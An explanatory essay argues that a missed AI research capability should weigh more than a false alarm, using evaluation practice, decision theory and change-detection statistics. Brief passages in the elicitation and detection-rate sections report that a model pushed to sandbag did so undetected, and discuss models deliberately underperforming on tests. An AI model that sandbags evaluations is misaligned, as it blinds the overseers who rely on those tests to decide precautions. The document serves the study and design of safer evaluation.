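# Irreversibility and detection lag as reasons to give heavy weight to missed AI research capability

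## What is the argument for giving heavy weight to a missed AI research capability?

AI research capability is an AI system's ability to do the work of developing AI, such as writing code, running experiments, and choosing what to try next. The large AI developers want their models to have it because researchers get more done when they can hand work to a model. They also treat it as a hazard, because a system that helps build its own successors could make AI improve faster than people can check it. Developers therefore test new models for this capability and use the results to help decide what precautions to take.

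Assessors testing a system for AI research capability can wrongly conclude that the capability is present (a false alarm, or false positive) or absent (a missed capability, or false negative). One argument holds that a miss deserves far more weight than a false alarm because the model is put to work on the developer's research at once, which speeds up further progress and shrinks the time left to respond before anyone notices.

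### How developers test for it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' usual procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer first sets a capability threshold, a level at which it will take further precautions. It then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, and people judge from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. Automated tests are faster than work with human experts but give weaker evidence.

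OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must tighten its security at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These thresholds may change, since Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting the document (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

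OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests. In one, Astra worked on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. It scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. In the other four, the model wrote fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, sped up the training of a small language model on a single chip, improved small open models within five hours, and entered 72 machine-learning competitions. OpenAI concluded that Astra does not reach High. Anthropic has also used softer evidence. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it combined task tests with a survey of its own staff and worked examples of where the model fell short of its research scientists and engineers.

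### Why a low score may not mean inability

Each of these scores depends on the test set-up as much as on the model. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing time and the software that lets it act over many steps (its scaffolding). A capable model scores badly if testers skimp on any of these. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than differences between model versions.

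OpenAI accepts the point in its own rules, where it treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In a small example from the Astra tests, OpenAI cut the time limit on the exercise with small open models from ten hours to five, so the test could not measure an improvement that would have come in the eighth hour.

A biology test in the same OpenAI card shows how much the test set-up can affect the result. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about laboratory know-how, well under OpenAI's warning line of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of them, as its safety training taught it to. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the same answers scored 90%, which is above the line. Refusals are easy to count, but when a model fails because it ran out of time or lacked a tool it needed, assessors have no standard way to estimate how much ability the test missed.

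Better elicitation does not fix every flaw that can make a test miss a capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists tests that leave out relevant abilities, cover too narrow a range of conditions, or examine components separately when the behaviour that matters comes from their combination. A model can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. When OpenAI pushed Astra to sandbag, the model could do so undetected.

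It is also statistically hard to show that a model lacks a capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* observes that current practice readily shows that a model can do something but rarely shows rigorously that it cannot. The paper treats the negative claim as a one-sided hypothesis test of whether the true success rate is below a chosen limit, given the number of successes in *n* independent trials. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so an assessor who sees no successes needs 299 straight failures to be 95% confident that *p* is under 1%. That many trials is practical for quiz questions but very demanding for research tasks that each run for hours. Even then, the failures would only rule out the ability under the elicitation used. If the set-up is poor, running more trials gives a more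 precise estimate of a success rate that understates what the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concluded that the field's current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

### What a miss looks like from inside

Suppose a developer scores a new model as a junior assistant that does well-specified jobs but needs a researcher to set up each experiment and read the results. In fact, with a longer run and better scaffolding, the model can plan and run experiments unaided. The developer's assessment and the model's actual ability correspond roughly to two of OpenAI's public goals. According to Fortune (2026), the company said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher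 by March 2028.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, often before or without any public release. Labour uplift is how many times more work the developer's staff get done with the model's help. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. It is normally smaller than the labour uplift because experiments also need chips and time, which extra labour doesn't supply.

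The detection lag runs from the day the capability or speed-up becomes real to the day someone able to act recognises it. If an engineer notices in the second week but nobody with authority hears of it, the lag continues. The decision window is the time left after the lag ends in which a response can still prevent the harm. Some harms in the meantime only cost money, such as a month of wasted computing. Others, such as the theft of a copy of the model, are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them afterwards by any acceptable means.

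False alarms tend to get noticed because they have visible effects. A launch slips or security spending goes up, and the people this annoys ask to see the evidence. A miss is easier to overlook because it changes nothing that anyone was watching. Matthew Childs (2026), who runs an automated research system, built a grader to check whether what his system learned in one domain carried over to another, and the results showed no transfer. He believed them for about two weeks and began to re-plan his research, until he saw that the score was exactly 1.64 for every source of learning, including shuffled data. The grader had been measuring something else, and a corrected version found transfer at about 98% of the achievable maximum. In a case Childs cites from other people's work, correcting the errors in a mathematics benchmark raised a leading model's score from about a third to about three-quarters,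 with no change to the model.

Childs thinks the asymmetry is roughly 90% likely, but his own evidence is thin for this purpose because it comes from one person's project on air-pollution and hydrology data. OpenAI provides a much more relevant example. It stopped relying on one of its older self-improvement tests after a review showed that some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions, so even the best researcher would have scored zero on them.

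### The argument in five steps

1. The developer puts the new model to work internally at once.
2. The model's work speeds up later AI progress.
3. People who could act recognise this late.
4. Some of the consequences cannot be undone.
5. A miss therefore costs much more than a false alarm, and should carry more weight when developers design tests and read borderline results.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent support for the early steps of the argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as two people from the companies concerned, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper notes that companies use the relevant systems internally first, and that much research could be automated without outsiders seeing it. Better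 software can be used for further research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

A loop could follow, in which more capable systems act as a larger research workforce and produce still more capable systems. Whether the loop speeds up depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but if *r* is below 1 it fades as good ideas get harder to find. The extreme outcome is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which automated software research compresses years of AI progress into months or less without more chips. Chan and colleagues write that once one begins, "the window for action may close". However, they call the evidence preliminary and judge that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level an explosion would need.

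Their paper is about acceleration and hardly discusses test errors. OpenAI offers better support for the concerns about late recognition and irreversibility. It began tracking self-improvement as a separate category because it saw a "potentially irremediable" risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration". Critics think the company's own threshold would delay recognition further. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, calls the Critical threshold too permissive, objects that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, and points out that Anthropic chose a twofold speed-up where OpenAI chose fivefold. The complaint about lateness is fair for one of OpenAI's two signs, which requires several months of fivefold progress and so cannot be met until those months have passed.

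The last step compares a miss with a false alarm, and the first four steps are not enough to settle it. The comparison also requires knowing how much harm a false alarm does and having a rough idea of how likely each error is, since the weight an error deserves is basically its harm multiplied by its probability. A miss does harm only if a correct result would have changed what the developer did. Under OpenAI's rules, missing a High model means going without some security controls, while missing a Critical one means that development isn't halted, which is a much greater loss.

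### The replies

There are three objections to this argument. The first is that progress is gradual, so the gap between what a model can do and what its assessors believe it can do stays small, and the next round of testing closes it. The second is that people who use the model every day, and outside testers, will see research speeding up whatever the model scored. The third is that computing power limits progress, so a large number of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

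Anthropic's published assessments are the best recent support for the replies that progress is gradual and visible, although Anthropic does not offer them as an answer to this argument. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers in AI research and on the expected trendline, and METR reached the same conclusion in its outside testing. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 in July, and in September it still placed Mythos 5.1 well below its researchers and engineers. Relying on these findings is somewhat circular, because the argument is about capabilities that this kind of assessment might miss. METR's testing reduces this problem only to the extent that METR was better than Anthropic at eliciting the model's capabilities.

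The sceptical case about computing power rests on 2025 work by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. As Chan and colleagues report it, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow this way.

The argument rests on separate premises, so it can fail in part. If limits on chips keep the research speed-up modest, most of the worry about runaway progress goes away, but a thief could still steal a model that its owner had under-protected because of a low score. If progress is fast but obvious to everyone, the detection lag shrinks towards zero and people correct a miss within days. If people notice a miss late but can reverse its effects, the harm is ordinary, which justifies some extra weight but not an overwhelming amount. Even if all four factual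 premises hold, the conclusion could still fail if false alarms are frequent and very harmful in themselves.

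## How do irreversibility and delay change the weight a miss should get?

Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing between taking precautions and carrying on when nobody is sure what a model can do. Let *p* be the probability, after all the testing, that the model has AI research capability. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning what the developer loses by taking precautions against a capability that isn't there. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that precautions would have prevented, less what they would have cost. Precautions then have an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, going without them has an expected cost of *pM*, and precautions are the better bet when

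*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should act once the capability is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the developer should act at a probability of 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, at 1%. Giving heavy weight to a miss therefore means acting at a low probability, so a developer can be right to tighten a model's security even when it is 85% sure that the model is harmless.

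*M* counts only preventable harm, so if better security would stop a third of thefts, a theft that would cause 100 units of harm gives an *M* of at most about 33.

The rule also means that the worse a miss would be, the more sensitive a test must be before a negative result can justify carrying on. Suppose assessors start out 30% confident that a model has the capability. Their tests catch it 60% of the time when it is present and wrongly report it 10% of the time when it is absent. After a negative result, the probability falls to 16%. That is low enough for the developer to carry on if the two errors are equally bad, but too high if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the tests caught the capability 90% of the time, a negative result would bring the probability down to about 5%, and the developer could carry on in both cases.

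### Adding lag and irreversibility

So far *M* has been a single number, but the cost of a miss depends on when people find out. Call the loss *R* if the developer recognises the capability in time to recover, and *I* if recognition comes after the decision window has closed and the harm is irreversible. Let *q* be the chance that recognition comes too late. The expected loss from carrying on is then

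*p*[(1 − *q*)*R* + *qI*].

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the capability, and that missing it causes a loss of 2 if the harm is recoverable and 20 if it is irreversible. Holding back causes a loss of 1 whether or not the model has the capability.

| Chance that recognition comes too late (*q*) | Expected loss from carrying on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | Carry on |
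| 25% | 0.65 | Carry on |
| 44% | 1.00 | About even |
| 75% | 1.55 | Hold back |
| 100% | 2.00 | Hold back |

The test result and the probability of the capability are the same in every row. Only the speed of recognition differs, and the better choice changes when *q* is near 0.44. A developer certain to notice in time should hold back only if *p* is above 50%, but that threshold falls to 5% for a developer certain to notice too late.

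Lag and irreversibility have to be considered together, as multiplying out the formula shows. The expected loss equals *pR* + *pq*(*I* − *R*), and the second term is everything that lag and irreversibility add. That term is zero if either *q* or *I* − *R* is zero, so raising the irreversible loss from 20 to 2,000 has no effect when recognition always comes in time, and neither does a longer lag when late losses are no worse than early ones.

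The result is very sensitive to the size of the irreversible loss. If the loss is 200 instead of 20, holding back becomes the better choice above a *q* of about 4%, and almost any lag is enough to justify it. The dispute is then about whether 200 is realistic, which is much harder to settle with data than the length of a lag. The result also depends on how well holding back works. The example assumes that it removes the whole loss of 20. If it removes only half, carrying on is better at every *q* below 100%.

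### Why keeping a choice open has value

Holding back has so far been treated only as a loss, but it also gives people time to learn more. In the 1970s, economists worked out what that time is worth while studying whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a case where development is permanent, the value of the untouched land is uncertain, and land preserved this year can still be developed next year. Claude Henry published a similar analysis of irreversible investments the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the two papers as showing that a decision-maker facing an all-or-nothing choice should delay if the choice is irreversible, its benefits are uncertain and more information may come, even when waiting has some downside.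 This holds even if the decision-maker isn't averse to risk.

The same reasoning applies to internal deployment. Suppose deploying a harmless model is worth 5 in total, including 1 in the first month. There is a 10% chance that the model has a capability assessors missed, in which case deploying it causes an irreversible loss of 20.

- Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5.
- Waiting a month, learning nothing and then deploying is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6.
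- Waiting a month, learning the truth and deploying only if the model is harmless is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

Waiting is better than deploying now because of what can be learned during the month. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves this out, so it compares 2.5 with zero and favours deploying now. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with information and waiting without it, which is 2.0 here. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, describes it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value used in the study of business investment, which is the net gain from waiting. Here the net gain is 3.6 − 2.5 = 1.1, which is less than the quasi-option value because waiting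 itself loses some value.

If the extra month of testing brings no information, waiting is worse than deploying now. If it would catch the capability half the time, without false alarms, waiting is worth 2.6, slightly more than deploying now. At a 40% catch rate, waiting is worth 2.4, which is less than deploying now.

This complicates the argument about missed capabilities. Slow recognition makes carrying on more dangerous, because it raises *q*. But if recognition is slow because the tests are poor, a short pause to rerun them teaches people little and loses most of its option value. A pause is worth much more if the developer uses it for something that could change its mind, such as longer runs or better scaffolding.

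### Limits of the option-value argument

Expecting better information later doesn't always favour caution now. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that when people choose how much to do, and not just whether to do it, this expectation can lead them to do either more or less today. One of his examples is a firm that buys machinery now and hires workers later, after learning what its product will sell for. The prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they can't.

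*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies this directly to precaution. In its model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption over two periods. Between the periods, scientists may learn how toxic the good is. That prospect has two opposite effects on consumption in the first period. People can consume more now, since they can cut back later if the news is bad. But because their later exposure will depend on the news, they also face more risk in the future, which is a reason to consume less now.

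Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Risk aversion is a dislike of uncertain outcomes, while prudence is the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues find that better information leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion. For the commonly used family of preferences with constant relative risk aversion γ, the ratio of prudence to risk aversion is (γ + 1)/γ, which exceeds 2 only when γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

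A separate objection is that precautions can be irreversible too. Charles Kolstad made this point about pollution control in 1996, in a passage that Gollier and colleagues quote. A company that buys equipment to cut pollution and then learns that the pollution was harmless "cannot instantly reduce the abatement capital stock". The OECD likewise notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the same argument against precautionary rules in general. A developer that pauses can start again, but it can't recover the lost months, and it may never regain the lead if a less careful rival overtakes it. Option value therefore exists on both sides, and the comparison depends on which loss is larger and harder to undo.

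Narain and colleagues think the critics have overstated their case. They argue that the condition Gollier and colleagues found is sufficient but not necessary for the original result. They also argue that the result holds in Epstein's example under a broader definition of flexibility, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* takes a similar view but identifies an important exception when people strongly dislike shifting consumption from one period to another. It adds that the result holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility.

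That last condition is plausible for AI research capability, since learning that a model is worth stealing is more useful before a theft than after. The original all-or-nothing result fits the decision to start internal deployment fairly well. It fits less well when the developer is choosing how much work to give a model already in use, because the answer then depends on how losses build up with use. The option-value argument is therefore a good reason to delay a first deployment if better tests are about to arrive, but a weaker reason to restrict a model indefinitely.

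### How quickly could anyone notice?

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between late recognition and false alarms since the 1950s, in a field called quickest change detection. Someone watches a stream of measurements that will change in character at some point, and wants to raise the alarm soon after the change without raising it too often beforehand. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) quotes a popular book co-written by the statistician Gary Lorden, which describes the task as determining "that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations".

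Suppose a developer measures the speed of its research once a month. The figure varies around a steady average until a new model starts speeding up the work, and then the average rises. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a single month's figure looks extreme. It catches large jumps but often misses small, lasting ones, because it uses only the latest month's figure.

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead. Each month the monitor takes how likely the new figure would be if the change had happened, divides it by how likely the figure would be if it had not, and adds the logarithm of the result to the total. The total rises when figures are typical of the new state and falls when they are typical of the old one. Whenever it falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so that a long quiet period doesn't leave a large negative total for later evidence to overcome.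 The alarm sounds when the total passes a fixed limit. Page called this the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example with ten samples of ordinary data followed by ten in which the average has risen slightly. The monitor that looks at one sample at a time misses the change, while CUSUM raises the alarm at the third sample after it. Such an early alarm was lucky, since the approximate formula in the same lecture slides gives an average delay of about 22 samples for a change that small.

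In 1963 Albert Shiryaev took a different approach, with a monitor that assumes a fixed chance of the change happening in any given month and updates the probability that it has already happened as each figure comes in. The best policy is to raise the alarm when this probability passes a level set by how much harm delays and false alarms do. This extends the rule at the start of the section to evidence that arrives over time. If the chance of a change is 2% a month, and three successive figures are each four times as likely after a change as before it, the probability rises to 8%, then 29%, then 64%. A developer that acts at 10% would respond in the second month, one month earlier than a developer that waits for 50%.

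Nobody has a reliable estimate of the monthly probability that an AI model will start speeding up research, but Lorden's 1971 version of the problem doesn't require one. Lorden judged a monitor by its average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful run of data. He proved that Page's method is close to the best possible by this measure when false alarms are rare. Moustakides later proved that it is exactly the best for any permitted rate of false alarms (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009, *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*).

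The theory gives a simple approximation for the shortest achievable average delay:

delay ≈ ln(*G*) / *D*.

*G* is the average time between false alarms, and *D* is the average information each observation gives about the change, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log-likelihood ratio once the change has happened). *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that a monitor must collect ln(*G*) units of evidence before it sounds to keep false alarms as rare as one in *G* observations. Each observation supplies about *D* units, so the formula divides ln(*G*) by *D*. In that paper's application, detecting when a language model starts making things up, each word fragment supplies about 3.5 units. A monitor allowed one false alarm per thousand fragments would therefore need only about two fragments.

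Monthly figures on research progress carry much less information. If the speed-up raises the average by one standard deviation, the typical size of the monthly fluctuations, *D* is 0.5. The delay is then about 8 months for a developer that tolerates one false alarm every 60 months, and about 5 months for one that tolerates one every 12 months.

These figures are too high because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) warn about this in *Quickest Change Detection* and show that even a more refined formula can be well off. In their simulations, it predicted a delay of 10.3 observations when the chance of a false alarm was 12%, but the actual average was 6.9. When false alarms were extremely rare, it predicted 30.2 and the actual average was 27.6. David Siegmund's formula, which Bourazas gives for CUSUM, works better for small *G*. The table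 applies both to the monthly example.

| Rise in the monthly average | False alarms allowed | ln(*G*)/*D* | Siegmund's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | One in 60 months | 8.2 months | 5.1 months |
| One standard deviation | One in 12 months | 5.0 months | 2.7 months |
| Half a standard deviation | One in 60 months | 33 months | 12 months |
| Half a standard deviation | One in 12 months | 20 months | 4.9 months |

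Even the best possible monitor therefore takes months to detect a speed-up of this size from monthly data. Accepting five times as many false alarms roughly halves the delay for the larger change and cuts it by more for the smaller one. Small changes take much longer to detect, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also notes. A research speed-up that builds gradually is hard to catch early because it starts small.

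More information shortens the delay without adding false alarms. If a developer tracked four independent signals, each as informative as the first, *D* would rise from 0.5 to 2 a month, and the simple formula would give a delay of about 2 months instead of 8. But signals from inside one company are rarely independent, because a busy month tends to affect all of them.

We can also add detection delays to the earlier example, where holding back became the better choice once *q* passed 0.44. Suppose the irreversible loss comes four months after the speed-up begins, and detection delays follow an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do. With an average delay of 5.1 months, the chance of recognising the speed-up too late is about 46%, so the developer should hold back. With an average delay of 2.7 months, it is about 23%, and the developer can carry on. A more sensitive alarm can therefore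 replace holding back, as long as the extra false alarms do less harm than delaying the work would.

Moustakides and colleagues describe a version of the problem that suits a developer willing to accept many false alarms in order to catch the real change quickly. The monitor restarts after each false alarm. A method that grew out of Shiryaev's work is optimal in this setting, although it differs noticeably from CUSUM only for small changes. The mathematics assumes that people take the tenth alarm as seriously as the first, which is doubtful in a real organisation.

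Good monitoring can work without constant lengthy testing. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a method that skips observations while the probability of a change is low and resumes them when it rises. In their example, it cut the number of observations by more than half and kept the detection delay within 10% of the best possible. A developer could similarly run quick checks all the time and save its longest evaluations for when the results look suspicious. Skipping observations this way depends on a usable starting probability, which Lorden's approach was designed to do without.

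Real monitoring would probably do worse than the table suggests. The basic theory assumes a sudden, lasting change, independent measurements, and full knowledge of how the data look before and after the change. Methods that don't require knowing the size of the change have nearly the same delay when false alarms are rare. Dependence between measurements is a more serious problem. Bourazas shows that a monitor designed to give one false alarm in 200 observations gives one in 38 when each measurement is moderately correlated with the one before. Measurements of research progress are probably correlated in this way, so a developer would have to accept more false alarms or raise the limit and wait longer to detect a change.

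### What if no test covers the capability?

Change detection works only if the measurements respond to the change. A set of capability tests may include nothing difficult enough to show what a new model can do, and then keeping longer records will not help. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this problem mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*.

Their model places all dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity, from 0 to 10 in the examples. Each test targets a point on the scale, and assessors take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate of how dangerous the AI system is. Tests aimed above the system's true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. A function *r*(*y*) describes how good the tests are at each level *y*. If the true level is *y*ₜ and the threshold of concern is *y*\*, the probability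 that assessors have still not noticed the crossing is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

The chance of a miss thus depends on how much testing covers the range between the threshold and the system's true level. Tests below the threshold do not help detect the crossing, however good they are. When *r* is a constant *k*, each further unit of capability reduces the probability of a continuing miss by the same proportion.

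Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 and let the true level rise by 1 per time step. Good tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, while tests a quarter as sensitive take 1.5 steps. When the system reaches the top of the scale, the weaker tests still have a chance of just under 10% of not having detected the crossing.

The results are worse in a second version, where test sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is then about 10% for the developer with good tests and 40% for the one with weak tests. If the threshold lies above level 6, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% for both, so being good at measuring today's models gives almost no protection.

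The average lag can be misleading in these cases. For the weak tests, it falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when coverage gets worse, because the average includes only crossings that someone eventually detects, and with poor coverage most of the late detections never happen. Historical records of how long people took to notice a capability have the same bias, since they can't include capabilities that nobody has noticed yet.

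The published lags correspond to sensitivities of about 2 for the good tests and 0.5 for the weak ones, which can be used to estimate *q*. If the developer has to recognise the crossing within one step, the chance of being too late is about 14% with the good tests and 61% with the weak ones. In the earlier example, holding back became justified when this chance exceeded 44%. The same 10% suspicion would therefore justify carrying on in a company with good tests but holding back in one with weak tests, so applying a fixed weight on misses to every developer would be wrong for at least one of them.

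Bova and colleagues find that concentrating tests just above the threshold leaves assessors with little idea how close a system is until it crosses. People might see no sign of danger, cut spending on tests and be unprepared when a test finally detects it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and harder tests for what may come next. They also simulate what happens if competition reduces spending on new tests. Estimates become more accurate at first, while the early tests still cover the systems, and then fall far behind just past the threshold. This early improvement could convince people that they understand the danger shortly before they lose track of it.

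The model probably overestimates how often tests catch a capability, because it treats each test's chance of missing it as independent of the others. If a developer runs every test with the same poor scaffolding, or an AI model deliberately underperforms on all of them, every test will miss the capability. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that underperformance can reduce sensitivity, and that people may dismiss an early warning as a false positive when a deadline is near. If they do, testing promptly does not shorten the detection lag.

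The model leaves out false alarms, so it can't be used to work out how many a developer should accept in return for a shorter lag. It also leaves out the harm that an undetected capability causes and the time people need to respond. Its lags are in units of AI progress, not months, so if progress speeds up, more of it goes unnoticed during a lag of the same number of months.

The sensitivities are invented for illustration, and Bova and colleagues explain why they could not estimate real ones. For example, when METR tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, it reported pass rates for groups of tasks, with margins of error for the uncertainty from using those tasks rather than similar ones. These results show how well the model did but not how often the same tests would miss a model that had the capability, and *q* can't be calculated without that rate.

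## What happens inside a company before the capability is noticed, and what cannot be undone?

The first people to use a new AI model are usually the staff of the company that made it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic made substantial internal use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing it, and gave staff several unfinished snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the last stage of training. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) takes these examples from the companies' own documents.

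A model can contribute to research before assessors have finished testing it. If they then miss the capability, the work continues and more people assign tasks to the model, because nobody has given them a reason not to.

### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how far this has gone. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The supervision figures are also Anthropic's, as cited by Chan and colleagues. Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase, and agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

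| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
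| Agent working days per human working day in OpenAI's research organisation | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

None of these numbers measures research progress directly. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A Claude model judged which of the coding tasks had succeeded. OpenAI's 3.1 is based on how long agents ran, and an agent that runs for eight hours may achieve much more or much less than a person does in a day.

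People also still direct much of the work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

The rise from 1% to 26% bears most directly on detection, because people who supervise only at a high level see less of how the model works and have fewer chances to notice that it can do more than its assessors concluded. The rise took just five months, so a developer that checked once a year how closely its staff supervised AI could have missed it.

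OpenAI and Google made broader statements, which METR published in May. OpenAI said that staff used AI "in practically all parts of the company", and that agents helped train, evaluate and secure future models. Google said its staff used AI to varying degrees in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. Both statements confirm that the companies use their models to help develop the models' successors, but neither includes a number, so nobody could use them to tell whether the pace had changed since.

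### How much outsiders can see

The public "can't see what's going on inside AI labs", according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

One outside assessment shows how far such access currently goes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the headline finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had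 found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning, though they did learn that redactions had affected the report.

METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure what to make of it even though they had access to it. Some of the detection lag comes from ambiguous evidence, and wider access would not remove that part.

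### Will the strongest models stay inside?

Internal use does less to hide a capability if a public release soon follows, because thousands of outside users then try the model on their own problems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that can meaningfully contribute to AI research or keep them for themselves.

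The research team invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The team found seven of the interviewees through their papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One author read the transcripts for themes, and a Claude model sorted each person's answer into a category.

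The paper gives two different results. According to its abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. Its results section counts only the 20 who clearly addressed the question. Of these, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. The abstract describes a somewhat broader expectation, which may account for part of the difference, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two. The lower figure, 10 of 20, is safer to use because the paper shows how it breaks down.

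In twelve interviews, people mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason for companies to keep a model private. In ten, they mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments. One former company researcher thought $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1,000,000 in salaries. People in ten interviews also raised the need for revenue, which favors release. A startup founder thought people overrate the chances of secrecy, because companies must raise billions every year and show investors that sales are growing. Some interviewees expected companies to compromise by selling weaker versions and keeping the full model.

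The study included only 25 people, many of them chosen because they already worked on the subject, so it can't show what most AI researchers think. Its predictions also predate the rapid changes of 2026. Still, the disagreement is about how long a model stays inside the company. Even a company that plans to sell its model can use it first, so the first step of the argument holds on either view, and a quick release would only shorten the lag.

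### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally, as Pistillo notes. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which gives the state some information that doesn't depend on a product launch. This helps little with a missed capability, though, because a developer that has wrongly concluded its model can't do research will report that conclusion to the state.

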